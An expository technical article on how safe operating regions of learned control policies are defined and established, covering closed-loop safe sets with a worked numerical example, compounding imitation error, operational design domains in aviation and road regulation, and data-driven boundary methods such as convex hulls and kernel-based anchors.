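# Safe Operating Regions of Learned Control Policies, Established Offline and Online

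## What a safe operating region is

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn measurements into control actions such as a steering angle or a rotor speed. The physical system it controls is called the plant. The policy's safe operating region is the set of situations from which policy and plant together keep meeting a stated safety requirement, such as keeping a car on the road. Engineers establish the region partly before deployment, through specifications, recorded data, proofs and test runs, and partly during operation, when monitors detect that the system is near the edge of the region and fallback controllers take over. Most of the definitions come from control theory and apply to any controller, learned or not.

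### The closed loop and a running example

In a closed loop, each action changes the plant, and the changed plant supplies the policy's next input. Write $x_t$ for the condition of the plant at step $t$, $u_t$ for the action and $f$ for the plant's response. The policy $\pi$ picks $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, and the two together form a single map:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) = g(x_t)$$

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call $g$ the closed-loop map. Whether a starting state is safe depends on what happens when $g$ is applied repeatedly, so it can't be determined from the network or the plant alone. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, state that the existence, size and shape of a safe set all depend on the controller.

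A plant with one number as its state is enough to show most of what follows:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t, \qquad -1 \le u_t \le 1$$

The target is 0. Without control, the plant doubles its distance from 0 at every step. The learned policy outputs $-1.5x$ but limits its output to ±0.8, so it never uses the last fifth of the actuator's range. Safety requires that $|x|$ never exceed 2.

As long as $|x|$ is at most 0.8/1.5, about 0.53, the cut-off plays no part. The next state is $2x - 1.5x = 0.5x$, and the distance from the target halves at each step. For larger positive $x$ the policy outputs −0.8 and the next state is $2x - 0.8$. (The negative side is a mirror image.) Subtracting 0.8 from both sides gives

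$$x_{t+1} - 0.8 = 2(x_t - 0.8)$$

so the gap between $x$ and 0.8 doubles, whichever side $x$ is on. From 0.79 the loop runs through 0.78, 0.76, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.48, and then halves its way to 0. From 0.81 it runs through 0.82, 0.84, 0.88, 0.96, 1.12 and 1.44, and at the seventh step it reaches 2.08 and breaks the limit. At exactly 0.8 it stays put. The policy therefore settles from every $|x|$ below 0.8 and diverges from every $|x|$ above it.

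A policy that uses the full push of −1 can recover from some states where the learned policy fails. With that push, the same algebra gives $x_{t+1} - 1 = 2(x_t - 1)$, so the threshold moves to 1. From 0.9, full pushes lead to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a push of −0.4 then brings $x$ to 0, while the learned policy goes from 0.9 to 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. Above 1, no permitted action can bring $x$ back, because even the strongest push leaves it further out.

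### Why accuracy on single inputs is not enough

Suppose the policy learned from an expert that also outputs $-1.5x$ but cuts off at the full ±1. Starting at 0.9, the expert visits 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on. On those recorded states, the two controllers' actions differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, then agree exactly. The average error over twenty recorded steps is only 0.025, or 2.5% of the largest possible action, but the policy loses control of the plant when it acts on its own from the same start.

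Open-loop evaluations of driving models, which score single outputs on recorded inputs, have the same weakness. They test a policy on the states the expert visited, whereas closed-loop evaluations test it on the states it brings about itself (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on ordinary turns at junctions. Four leading models planned 86–95% of turns correctly from single frames of recorded drives. When those four and two others drove through turns in photorealistic simulators, the six passed 36% on average, and the best passed 68% on its best benchmark. Unfamiliar simulators may explain part of the drop, but the models still passed only 64% on average on the benchmarks their developers had trained or reported on. That average includes a policy the researchers trained themselves.

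Control theorists call the mechanism compounding error. Training on an expert's recordings keeps the policy's error small on the expert's states. Each small error then moves the plant slightly off that path, to states where training did nothing to keep the error small. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, express the bad case as

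$$J_{\text{traj}} \gtrsim C^T \cdot J_{\text{demo}}, \qquad C > 1$$

Here $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the squared action error on the recordings, $J_{\text{traj}}$ is the squared deviation from the expert when the policy runs by itself, and $T$ is the number of steps. In the running example, the gap doubles at each step once the cut-off applies, so the squared gap quadruples.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such growth can occur with a smooth, deterministic learned policy even when the plant is stable by itself. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns from expert recordings alone avoids this growth in general. These are worst-case results over families of problems. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation works when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough, and Zhang and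 colleagues get a similar effect by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording. A policy with low error on recordings can therefore behave either well or terribly in the loop.

Some evidence suggests, however, that a good open-loop score may help in choosing between models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores of driving models. Distance from the human path had no significant relation to closed-loop performance across seven models (rank correlation −0.36). A newer open-loop score that counts collisions, road departures and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight models. But such a score gives only one number per model, while a safe operating region describes which starts a given model can handle.

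### The definitions

The *state* $x_t \in \mathbb{R}^n$ is the vector of numbers that describe the plant at time $t$. For a car, these might be position, heading and speed.

An *operating condition* is a circumstance outside the state that affects behaviour, such as wind, load or wear. It enters the plant's response as an extra argument $w$, giving $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w)$. Suppose wear in the running example reduces each push to nine tenths of its size. The plant becomes $2x + 0.9u$, and the policy's boundary falls from 0.8 to 0.72 although the policy is unchanged. A region defined by $x$ alone therefore holds for only one condition.

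The safety requirement defines a constraint set, $\mathcal{C} = \{x : c(x) \ge 0\}$, with $c(x) = 2 - |x|$ in the example. A state in $\mathcal{C}$ meets the requirement now but may still lead to a violation that no control can prevent. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that approaches a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at no more than $\bar{u}$. The robot needs at least $v^2/(2\bar{u})$ of distance to stop. At 10 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres, so a robot 6 metres from the wall has not yet crashed but cannot avoid crashing.

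The *safe set* of a policy contains the states from which the closed loop stays in $\mathcal{C}$ forever:

$$\mathcal{S}_\pi = \{x : g^t(x) \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

where $g^t$ means $g$ applied $t$ times. In the example it is $|x| \le 0.8$. Letting the condition $w$ vary as well, and keeping the pairs $(x, w)$ that pass, gives the safe operating region.

A *forward invariant set* is one that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

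$$x \in \mathcal{S} \implies g(x) \in \mathcal{S}$$

The field relies on forward invariance because it turns a statement about all future time into a check on a single step. If $\mathcal{S}$ lies within $\mathcal{C}$ and no single step from a state in $\mathcal{S}$ leaves $\mathcal{S}$, then a trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{S}$ never breaks the requirement. In the example, the sets $|x| \le 0.5$ and $|x| \le 0.8$ are forward invariant, but $|x| \le 0.9$ is not, since the policy sends 0.9 to 1.0. Hobbs and colleagues call any forward invariant subset of the constraint set a safe set, and $\mathcal{S}_\pi$ is the largest of them.

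The *region of attraction* contains the starts from which the loop settles at its target $x^*$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x_0 : \lim_{t \to \infty} g^t(x_0) = x^*\}$$

In this example, the region of attraction is $|x| < 0.8$. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.8 never breaks the limit but never converges to 0, so that starting point is safe but outside the region of attraction. The difference between safety and attraction matters more in larger systems. For example, an aircraft circling in a holding pattern is safe but doesn't converge to any point.

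A *reachable set* contains everywhere the loop can get to from a given set of starts $\mathcal{X}_0$:

$$\mathcal{X}_{t+1} = g(\mathcal{X}_t)$$

with the union over all steps as the full set. From starts between 0.6 and 0.7 the example reaches states between 0.4 and 0.6, then between 0.2 and 0.4. From starts between 0.7 and 0.85, which straddle the boundary, the interval widens to 0.6–0.9 and then to 0.4–1.0.

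The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the plant safe, whether or not the learned policy would choose it:

$$\mathcal{S}^* = \{x_0 : \text{some } u_0, u_1, \ldots \in \mathcal{U} \text{ keep } x_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted actions. The literature also calls it the viability kernel or the maximal safe set. In the example it is $|x| \le 1$, and the plant can return to 0 from any $|x|$ below 1.

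An *inner approximation* is an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ that lies wholly inside the region it stands for. Together with the two sets above it gives a chain:

$$\hat{\mathcal{S}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}_\pi \subseteq \mathcal{S}^* \subseteq \mathcal{C}$$

An estimate of 0.5 for the policy's boundary is conservative, but 0.9 is too high to give an inner approximation, even if it is close to the true boundary.

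The middle inclusion holds in general. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) states, for plants under disturbance, that any set a given controller keeps safe lies inside the largest set that any controller could keep safe. The two sets can be equal, though. For a ball balanced by a motor of limited strength, *Ball on a beam* (2010) presents a controller whose region of attraction is the whole set of states from which the target can be reached. In the running example, raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 1 would also make the two sets equal, so the gap is a shortcoming of this policy rather than a physical limit.

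### Four regions that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a controller "works" in a certain range may mean any of four regions. The table lists the size of each in the running example. The first two sizes are invented, and the third follows from the halving shown above.

| Region | Where it comes from | Largest size of x |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A document stating the intended conditions, which for vehicles is the operational design domain | 0.9 |
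| Covered by data | The states in the training recordings | 0.6 |
| Proved or tested | A mathematical argument or a set of test runs | 0.5 (proved) |
| True | The behaviour of the closed loop | 0.8 |

A start at 0.85 fails even though it meets this specification, and a start at 0.7 succeeds even though it lies outside the data. A policy can therefore fail inside the region its training data cover and succeed outside it, and the driving study has cases of both. Gao and colleagues started cars 25 metres before a junction with small offsets from the nominal start. The models corrected offsets of 3° in heading and 1 m/s in speed well before the junction, but inside it they tolerated much less. Gao and colleagues also rotated the car by 4° at the entry to turns that three models normally passed. The models failed between a fifth and a third of those turns when the rotation was to one side and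 none when it was to the other, and the dangerous side depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The true region is thus wide in some directions and narrow in others, and a list of the states in the training set would not show its shape.

Test runs can also overstate the region. If the running example starts at 0.8001, it is still near 0.90 after ten steps and passes any ten-step test, but it breaks the limit at step 14. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same problem in a simple navigation task. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and kept the best five, which had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verification program, which searches all possible inputs for a violation, found unsafe inputs for all five. This kind of program checks the network's response to one input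 at a time, so on its own it does not show that the robot would ever reach that input. Here the danger was real, since the paper also reports collision rates of 0.21–0.62% for the five policies without protection.

Only a proof guarantees that the region it covers lies inside the true region, provided that the mathematical model of the plant is right. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation between the model and the real system invalidates the guarantee. In the worn-actuator case above, a correct proof for $|x| \le 0.8$ would apply only to the plant as it was before the actuator wore.

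### Offline and online

Offline methods evaluate a whole region before anyone uses the controller. In the running example, they determine the values of $x$ for which the loop stays safe. Online methods determine whether the policy should keep control in the current state, for example when $x$ is 0.85.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to supervise an unverified controller, each with different drawbacks. Engineers can compute a safe set in advance and then check whether the measured state lies in it, or the system can simulate, at every step, the path a backup controller would take from the plant's current state. Computing the set may become intractable for plants with many state variables. Simulating one path still takes little computation, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. In the navigation task of Corsi and colleagues, the online component that checked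 and corrected every action prevented all collisions, but it added an overhead of 31 to 40 times while overriding only 5–11% of the actions.

Online checks can also test the assumptions behind offline results. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* points out that an offline proof assumes that its model represents the operating environment well, and proposes monitors that compare the model with the environment while the system runs.

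At 0.85, the running example is outside the policy's region but inside the recoverable set. One more step under the policy takes it to 0.9, where full pushes can still bring it back. A second step takes it to 1.0, where the strongest push can only hold it in place.

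## Writing the region down by hand

Aircraft designers write a safe region down as a flight envelope, which gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft type may fly. They usually state speed as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) defines the envelope as the states in which the aircraft stays within its structural, aerodynamic, propulsion and control limits. It adds that engineers find those limits mainly by flight testing.

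The edge of an envelope can be gradual. Mballo and colleagues distinguish between a nominal regime, a degraded regime that an aircraft may enter briefly with extra wear, and a critical regime that it must never enter. A rule that forbids every excursion can also be dangerous, because after an engine failure a pilot may have to load the airframe slightly beyond its normal range to reach a runway.

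For automated vehicles, the corresponding document is the operational design domain (ODD). The car industry introduced the term, and aviation has adopted it for machine learning. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe how aviation engineers start from all the foreseeable conditions in which the aircraft has to work, then assign conditions to each subsystem. The conditions assigned to a learned component are its ODD. The ODD may be smaller than the aircraft's domain if the component can't handle all of it, or larger to leave a margin.

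### Parameters, ranges and relations

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts of an ODD the taxonomy and the ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and the ontology states how the parameters constrain one another.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into environmental ones such as wind and brightness, operational ones such as altitude and pitch angle, and those that describe the system's health. The health parameters determine whether the component must still work when, for example, a sensor has failed.

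Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a small example for a car that may drive itself only on motorways, without pedestrians, below 60 km/h. With $A_1$ for road type, $A_2$ for the presence of pedestrians and $A_3$ for speed, the specification is

$$A_1 = \text{motorway}, \qquad A_2 = \text{false}, \qquad A_3 < 60\ \text{km/h}$$

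and the car is inside its ODD when all three statements hold. Each statement compares one parameter with one fixed value, so a list of them always describes a box.

Relations between parameters don't fit in a box. Christensen and colleagues mention the tightest turn a car can make, which depends on its speed. Suppose the tyres can hold a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A car at speed $v$ on a bend of radius $r$ needs $v^2/r$, so the relation is

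$$r \ge \frac{v^2}{4}$$

At 10 m/s the car can take a bend with a radius of 25 metres, but at 20 m/s it needs a radius of 100 metres. A box that allows speeds up to 20 m/s therefore has to exclude every bend tighter than 100 metres, including those the car could easily take at 10 m/s. Christensen and colleagues find that experts can often state the ranges easily, but some relations are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather.

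### The take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues work through an ODD for a learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its specification allows Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The ODD excludes the corner of that rectangle where altitude is highest and speed is near zero, because no runway lies at 15,000 feet and so no aircraft stands still there before take-off.

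The specified region turns out to be too small in speed and too large in altitude. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed its limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement that becomes apparent only in operation and should have set the limit at 0.5. The designers also have too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above.

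| Region | Mach number | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Specified for the component | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Met in operation with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Left to the trained model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |

The component's operating region includes altitudes below sea level, but the model's does not, so the component has to keep those inputs from the model and handle them another way. Such inputs do occur, since Amsterdam's main airport lies about 11 feet below sea level.

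A simple range check catches a take-off at Mach 0.45 or at −500 feet, because Mach number and altitude are among the ODD's listed parameters. Kaakai and colleagues use the word *novelty* for cases that no such check can catch, which lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the designers had listed one more parameter.

The missing parameter in the paper's example is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day than on a cold one. A model trained only on cool days then receives an ordinary pair of inputs and produces a response suited to different flight conditions. In the example, the model treats Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as Mach 0.225. Those figures exaggerate the effect, since the absolute temperature would have to differ by more than 75% to produce them. Warming from 0 to 30 °C lowers the Mach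 number by about 5% at the same airspeed.

Actuator wear in the running example is a missing parameter of the same kind, because a document that lists only $x$ specifies the same region for a new plant and a worn one.

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelty at all. If the designers had a signal that revealed it, they would have put that signal on the list, and the case would no longer be novel. Sometimes the problem can be detected because the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise engineers have to find the missing parameter through analysis, testing or service records, and then add it to the ODD. Data errors can go undetected in a similar way. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the reading passes every altitude check.

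Published checklists help with the search. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* compares several for road vehicles and finds that they overlap substantially, but that none is claimed to be complete.

### A drone that ran past its training range

Overlooked parameters have caused problems in real flights. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network to steer a small fixed-wing drone towards other aircraft. The network learned in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It converts the drone's flight data and camera-based estimates of the target's position directly into throttle and control-surface commands.

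An early version of the policy also received the time since the start of the engagement. In simulation this number stayed within bounds, because every run ended with an interception, a failure or a time limit. In flight tests the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon far exceeded the training range, and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers concluded that the input added nothing to the policy's decisions and hindered the move from simulation to flight.

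A written limit would have exposed this problem, since elapsed time was an input to the policy and anyone could have compared it with the longest training run. A mismatch in update rate was harder to see. The policy had trained on flight data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, while early flights supplied 10 to 20 updates a second. Because the update rate is not an input, every input could be within its range while the timing was wrong. Van Hamersveld and colleagues count matching the two rates among the project's key insights. Neither elapsed time nor update rate is related to weather or terrain, where someone drawing up an ODD would naturally look first.

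### Why the work does not scale

Suppose the experts do find every relevant parameter, and that there are twelve. To record where the policy works, they divide each range into five bands, such as calm, light, moderate, strong and severe wind. The number of cells is

$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$$

A simulator that tests one cell per second takes more than seven and a half years to visit each cell once, and each run tests only a single point in its cell. Adding a thirteenth parameter multiplies the work by five. Dividing each of the original twelve parameters into ten bands instead of five raises the number of cells to a trillion.

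Nobody would write out 244 million entries, of course. Experts write rules, and the rules have to include the relations. Twelve parameters form

$$\binom{12}{2} = 66$$

pairs, and for each pair someone has to ask whether the safe range of one parameter depends on the value of the other. They also form 220 triples. An experienced engineer can dismiss many of these at a glance on physical grounds. A learned policy, however, adds relations of its own that physics doesn't predict, such as the one-sided sensitivity to rotation that Gao and colleagues found in driving models.

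Twelve parameters is also a small number. The interceptor's policy receives 38 numbers at each moment, and dividing the range of each into five bands would give about $4 \times 10^{26}$ cells. Most of those cells could never occur, because many of the 38 numbers depend on one another. But the experts again need to know how the numbers are related to tell which cells can occur.

Straight limits on single parameters also fit the shape of the region poorly, either cutting off safe conditions or letting in unsafe ones. The limit in the bend example is a parabola, and the true boundary of a closed loop can be far more irregular.

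Finally, the boundary applies to only one trained network. If retraining lowers the cut-off in the running example from 0.8 to 0.7, the boundary moves with it, and a document that correctly allowed 0.75 is now wrong. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies. Once one of them had succeeded in flight, they stopped training and used it for all later flight tests, to keep its performance and limitations comparable. They kept it even after finding a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in the simulator as in reality. A new policy would probably have flown better, but their flight results would not have applied to it.

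### Ways to cut the work

A *polytope* is a region with flat faces. Each face is a linear relation between parameters, so a polytope can follow a sloping boundary where a box can't. In the bend example, a straight line through the true limits at 10 and 20 m/s requires a radius of 62.5 metres at 15 m/s, where the true limit is 56.25 metres. Using two shorter lines reduces the largest gap from 6.25 metres to about 1.6. The number of faces needed to improve the fit rises steeply with the number of parameters. For a smoothly curved convex region with twelve parameters, halving the error takes roughly 45 times as many faces.

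These lines err on the safe side only because the region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With different parameters, the region may not be convex. Road data often describe a bend by its curvature, $1/r$. The car can take a curvature of 0.04 per metre at 10 m/s and of 0.01 at 20 m/s. A convex polytope that contains both points also contains the one halfway between them, a curvature of 0.025 at 15 m/s. That point requires a sideways acceleration of 5.6 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 4. Christensen and colleagues criticise polytopes because they can't represent nonlinear relations and because a convex hull around known good points may enclose bad ones.

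*Micro-ODDs* are small pieces of an ODD, each with its own limits and validation tests. Designers might write one for dry roads and another, with a lower speed limit, for wet roads. Each piece can be a plain box even if the whole region is curved. But the number of pieces multiplies with every parameter the designers split, just as the number of cells did. The vehicle also has to detect which piece it is in, so separate limits for wet and icy roads are useful only if it can distinguish water from ice. A manoeuvre may begin in one piece and end in another, so tests confined to single pieces can miss failures at the borders.

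With *pairwise coverage*, testers choose runs so that, for any two parameters, every combination of bands occurs at least once, instead of testing every cell. Twelve parameters with five bands each have 66 × 25 = 1,650 such combinations, and one run covers 66 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough. Testers who rely on this assume that failures need no more than two unfavourable values at a time. Forty runs cover at most 8,800 of the 27,500 three-way combinations, so they may miss a failure that needs low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings together.

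*Model-based tools* automate the clerical part of this work. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes a tool in which an expert enters the parameters and limits as a tree. The tool exports them to a file, and a program turns the file into a monitor that checks flight data against the limits. One example is a drone whose learned component looks for people on a landing spot. Its ODD limits altitude to between 20 and 50 metres, speed to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll to within 10 degrees of level. These limits match the conditions of the training recordings. People would look too small in the image from above 50 metres and too large from below 20.

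Such a tool keeps the monitor consistent with the document, but the expert still has to supply the right content. The drone's ODD leaves out time of day and image brightness, although Torens and colleagues name both as properties it could include. An expert can also enter conditions that no sensor can check. Torens and colleagues point out that "cobblestone" is easy to write into an ODD but may be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor. Numerical definitions, such as defining light rain by droplet size and rainfall rate, solve part of this problem. They also matter before deployment, since *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* finds that existing definitions are often too ambiguous to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they name.

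Very detailed descriptions can become intractable, so Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse ODD and refining an element only where more detail turns out to affect the vehicle. This keeps the document readable, but it works only if someone notices where the detail matters. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, proposes including the conditions in which the risk from a failure of the automation stays acceptable. This method requires estimating that risk for each set of conditions. Cho demonstrated it on a simple forward collision-avoidance system.

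### What aviation guidance asks for

European aviation guidance calls for developers of learned components to define an ODD, but as of December 2026 most of the detailed texts are still drafts. The main guidance is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on artificial intelligence. Its latest final version, Issue 02 (March 2024), has a section on operational domains and ODDs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA requires an ODD but does not prescribe tools or a process for producing one.

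In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that developers should provide evidence that the system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators ask developers questions such as where the boundaries of that domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. Regulators should also ask how developers detect degraded performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions are meant for discussion and do not set a numerical threshold for leaving an ODD.

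Two EASA proposals would extend this framework. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, would add reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules of each branch of aviation. EASA's September paper still describes Issue 03 and the 2025 specifications as proposals.

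Industry is also writing its own standard. SAE International's G-34 committee and WG-114, a working group of the European standards body EUROCAE, are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues, whose work contributes to the document, wrote in 2023 that aviation standards still lacked a rigorous process for developing an ODD, validating it and checking how well the evidence covers it.

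When EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, the target for publication was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. A separate analysis of the remaining gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so developers of policies like the interceptor's will have to wait longer for guidance that fits their method.

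### What road rules and standards ask for

Standards for road vehicles had already settled the vocabulary. SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on place, weather, time of day and traffic. ISO 34503 supplies a taxonomy for describing those conditions. Shakeri argues that the taxonomy classifies driving environments rather than ODDs, because an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design. According to a passage of ISO 34503 that Shakeri quotes, monitoring the ODD is essential for deciding when to ask the driver to take over or when to begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

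Unlike standards of this kind, which are not law by themselves, UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation in which the system will hand control back to the driver. The system must recognise those situations while driving.

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations went further and adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management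 system and to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads. They must also document a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system can safely perform the whole driving task, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale.

Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185, because the United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments as a draft regulation and they have six months to object. On that timetable, the regulation is adopted but not yet in force in early December 2026.

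According to congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act*, a US Senate bill would require manufacturers to define each system's ODD, submit the definition to the national road-safety agency and publish it. They would also have to ensure that the system does not operate outside its ODD.

With simpler driver-assistance systems, the driver must still notice when the vehicle leaves the ODD. Cho studied accidents and research on human cognition to find out why drivers fail to notice. Some cannot observe the relevant condition, some could observe it but don't, and others don't know the limits. An automatic check avoids lapses of attention and memory, but it also fails when no sensor measures the relevant condition.

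## Deriving the region from recorded data

Engineers can record the states and conditions in which a system has operated and draw a boundary around them, instead of asking experts to describe the region. The records capture relations between parameters that experts find hard to state. For example, if a car's recordings contain fast driving only on wide bends, a boundary that follows the records closely excludes fast driving on tight bends, without anyone writing a rule for it. The resulting region depends on how the boundary treats gaps between records and on what the records are evidence of.

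### Convex hulls

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded points $x_1, \ldots, x_N$. It consists of every weighted average of them:

$$\text{conv} = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

In 1994, Courrieu proposed the convex hull of the training data as the region in which to rely on a neural network, according to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024).

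As in the bend example, the point halfway between two good points can be bad. Suppose an aircraft has recorded one intruder 1,000 feet above it and another 1,000 feet below it, each five seconds before the closest approach. The hull must also contain the point halfway between these records, which is an intruder at the aircraft's own altitude five seconds before the closest approach.

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) measured the prediction errors that such gaps can cause. The study trained small neural networks to imitate a known formula on eight two-dimensional data sets, then used an optimiser to find the input inside the hull with the lowest predicted value. On a banana-shaped data set, the optimiser returned a point in the hollow of the banana, where there were no data, and the network's prediction there was off by 8.52. With a boundary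 that followed the data more closely, the error was 0.11. A few noisy outliers can cause similar errors by stretching the hull. On a noisy, box-shaped data set, the error was 2.14 with the hull and 0.07 with the closer boundary. On three of the eight data sets, the choice of boundary made almost no difference.

The hull can include forbidden states when there are two parameters, but it may reject nearly everything when there are hundreds. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* cites an argument that, with a hundred or more parameters, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. A new point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every recorded point in even one direction, and a space with that many parameters has a great many directions.

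### One-class classifiers and density estimates

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of two classes, but operating records usually contain only one, the conditions that occurred. One-class classifiers learn a boundary from that class alone. The one-class support vector machine, which Schweidtmann and colleagues used for their closer boundary, scores a new point by its similarity to certain recorded points and accepts it if the score reaches a cut-off $\rho$:

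$$\sum_i a_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2\big) \ge \rho$$

Training sets the weights $a_i$ and the cut-off. The engineer sets $\gamma$, which controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and the maximum share of records that may fall outside the region. The method can therefore discard outliers, which a hull can't do.

Another way to derive the region is to estimate the density of records at each point and include every point where it exceeds a chosen level. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that this requires more data, because the estimate has to be accurate everywhere, not only near the boundary.

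### The kernel method

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a related method specifically for deriving an ODD. They call each retained record an *anchor point* and place a bell-shaped function, or kernel, on it. The height of the bell at a point $x$ is the anchor's local affinity:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{v_{ik}}\Big)$$

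where $k$ runs over the parameters and $v_{ik}$ sets the width of the bell along each of them. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines all the anchors:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so support from weak neighbours accumulates but never exceeds 1.

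The widths come from the spacing of the data. Let $\tilde d$ be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and $d_{ik}$ the distance from anchor $i$ to its own nearest neighbour along parameter $k$. Leaving out a tiny floor that keeps the arithmetic stable, the rule is

$$v_{ik} = \tilde d^{\,2} \ln N \cdot e^{-d_{ik}/\tilde d}$$

Anchors in dense areas get wider bells than isolated anchors do, so that their bells bridge the gaps to their neighbours. With a single parameter, an anchor three times as far from its neighbour as the median has a bell about 37% as wide as a typical one, so a lone record counts as weak evidence about nearby states. Christensen and colleagues first merge repeated records of the same state, because duplicates would push the measured spacing towards zero.

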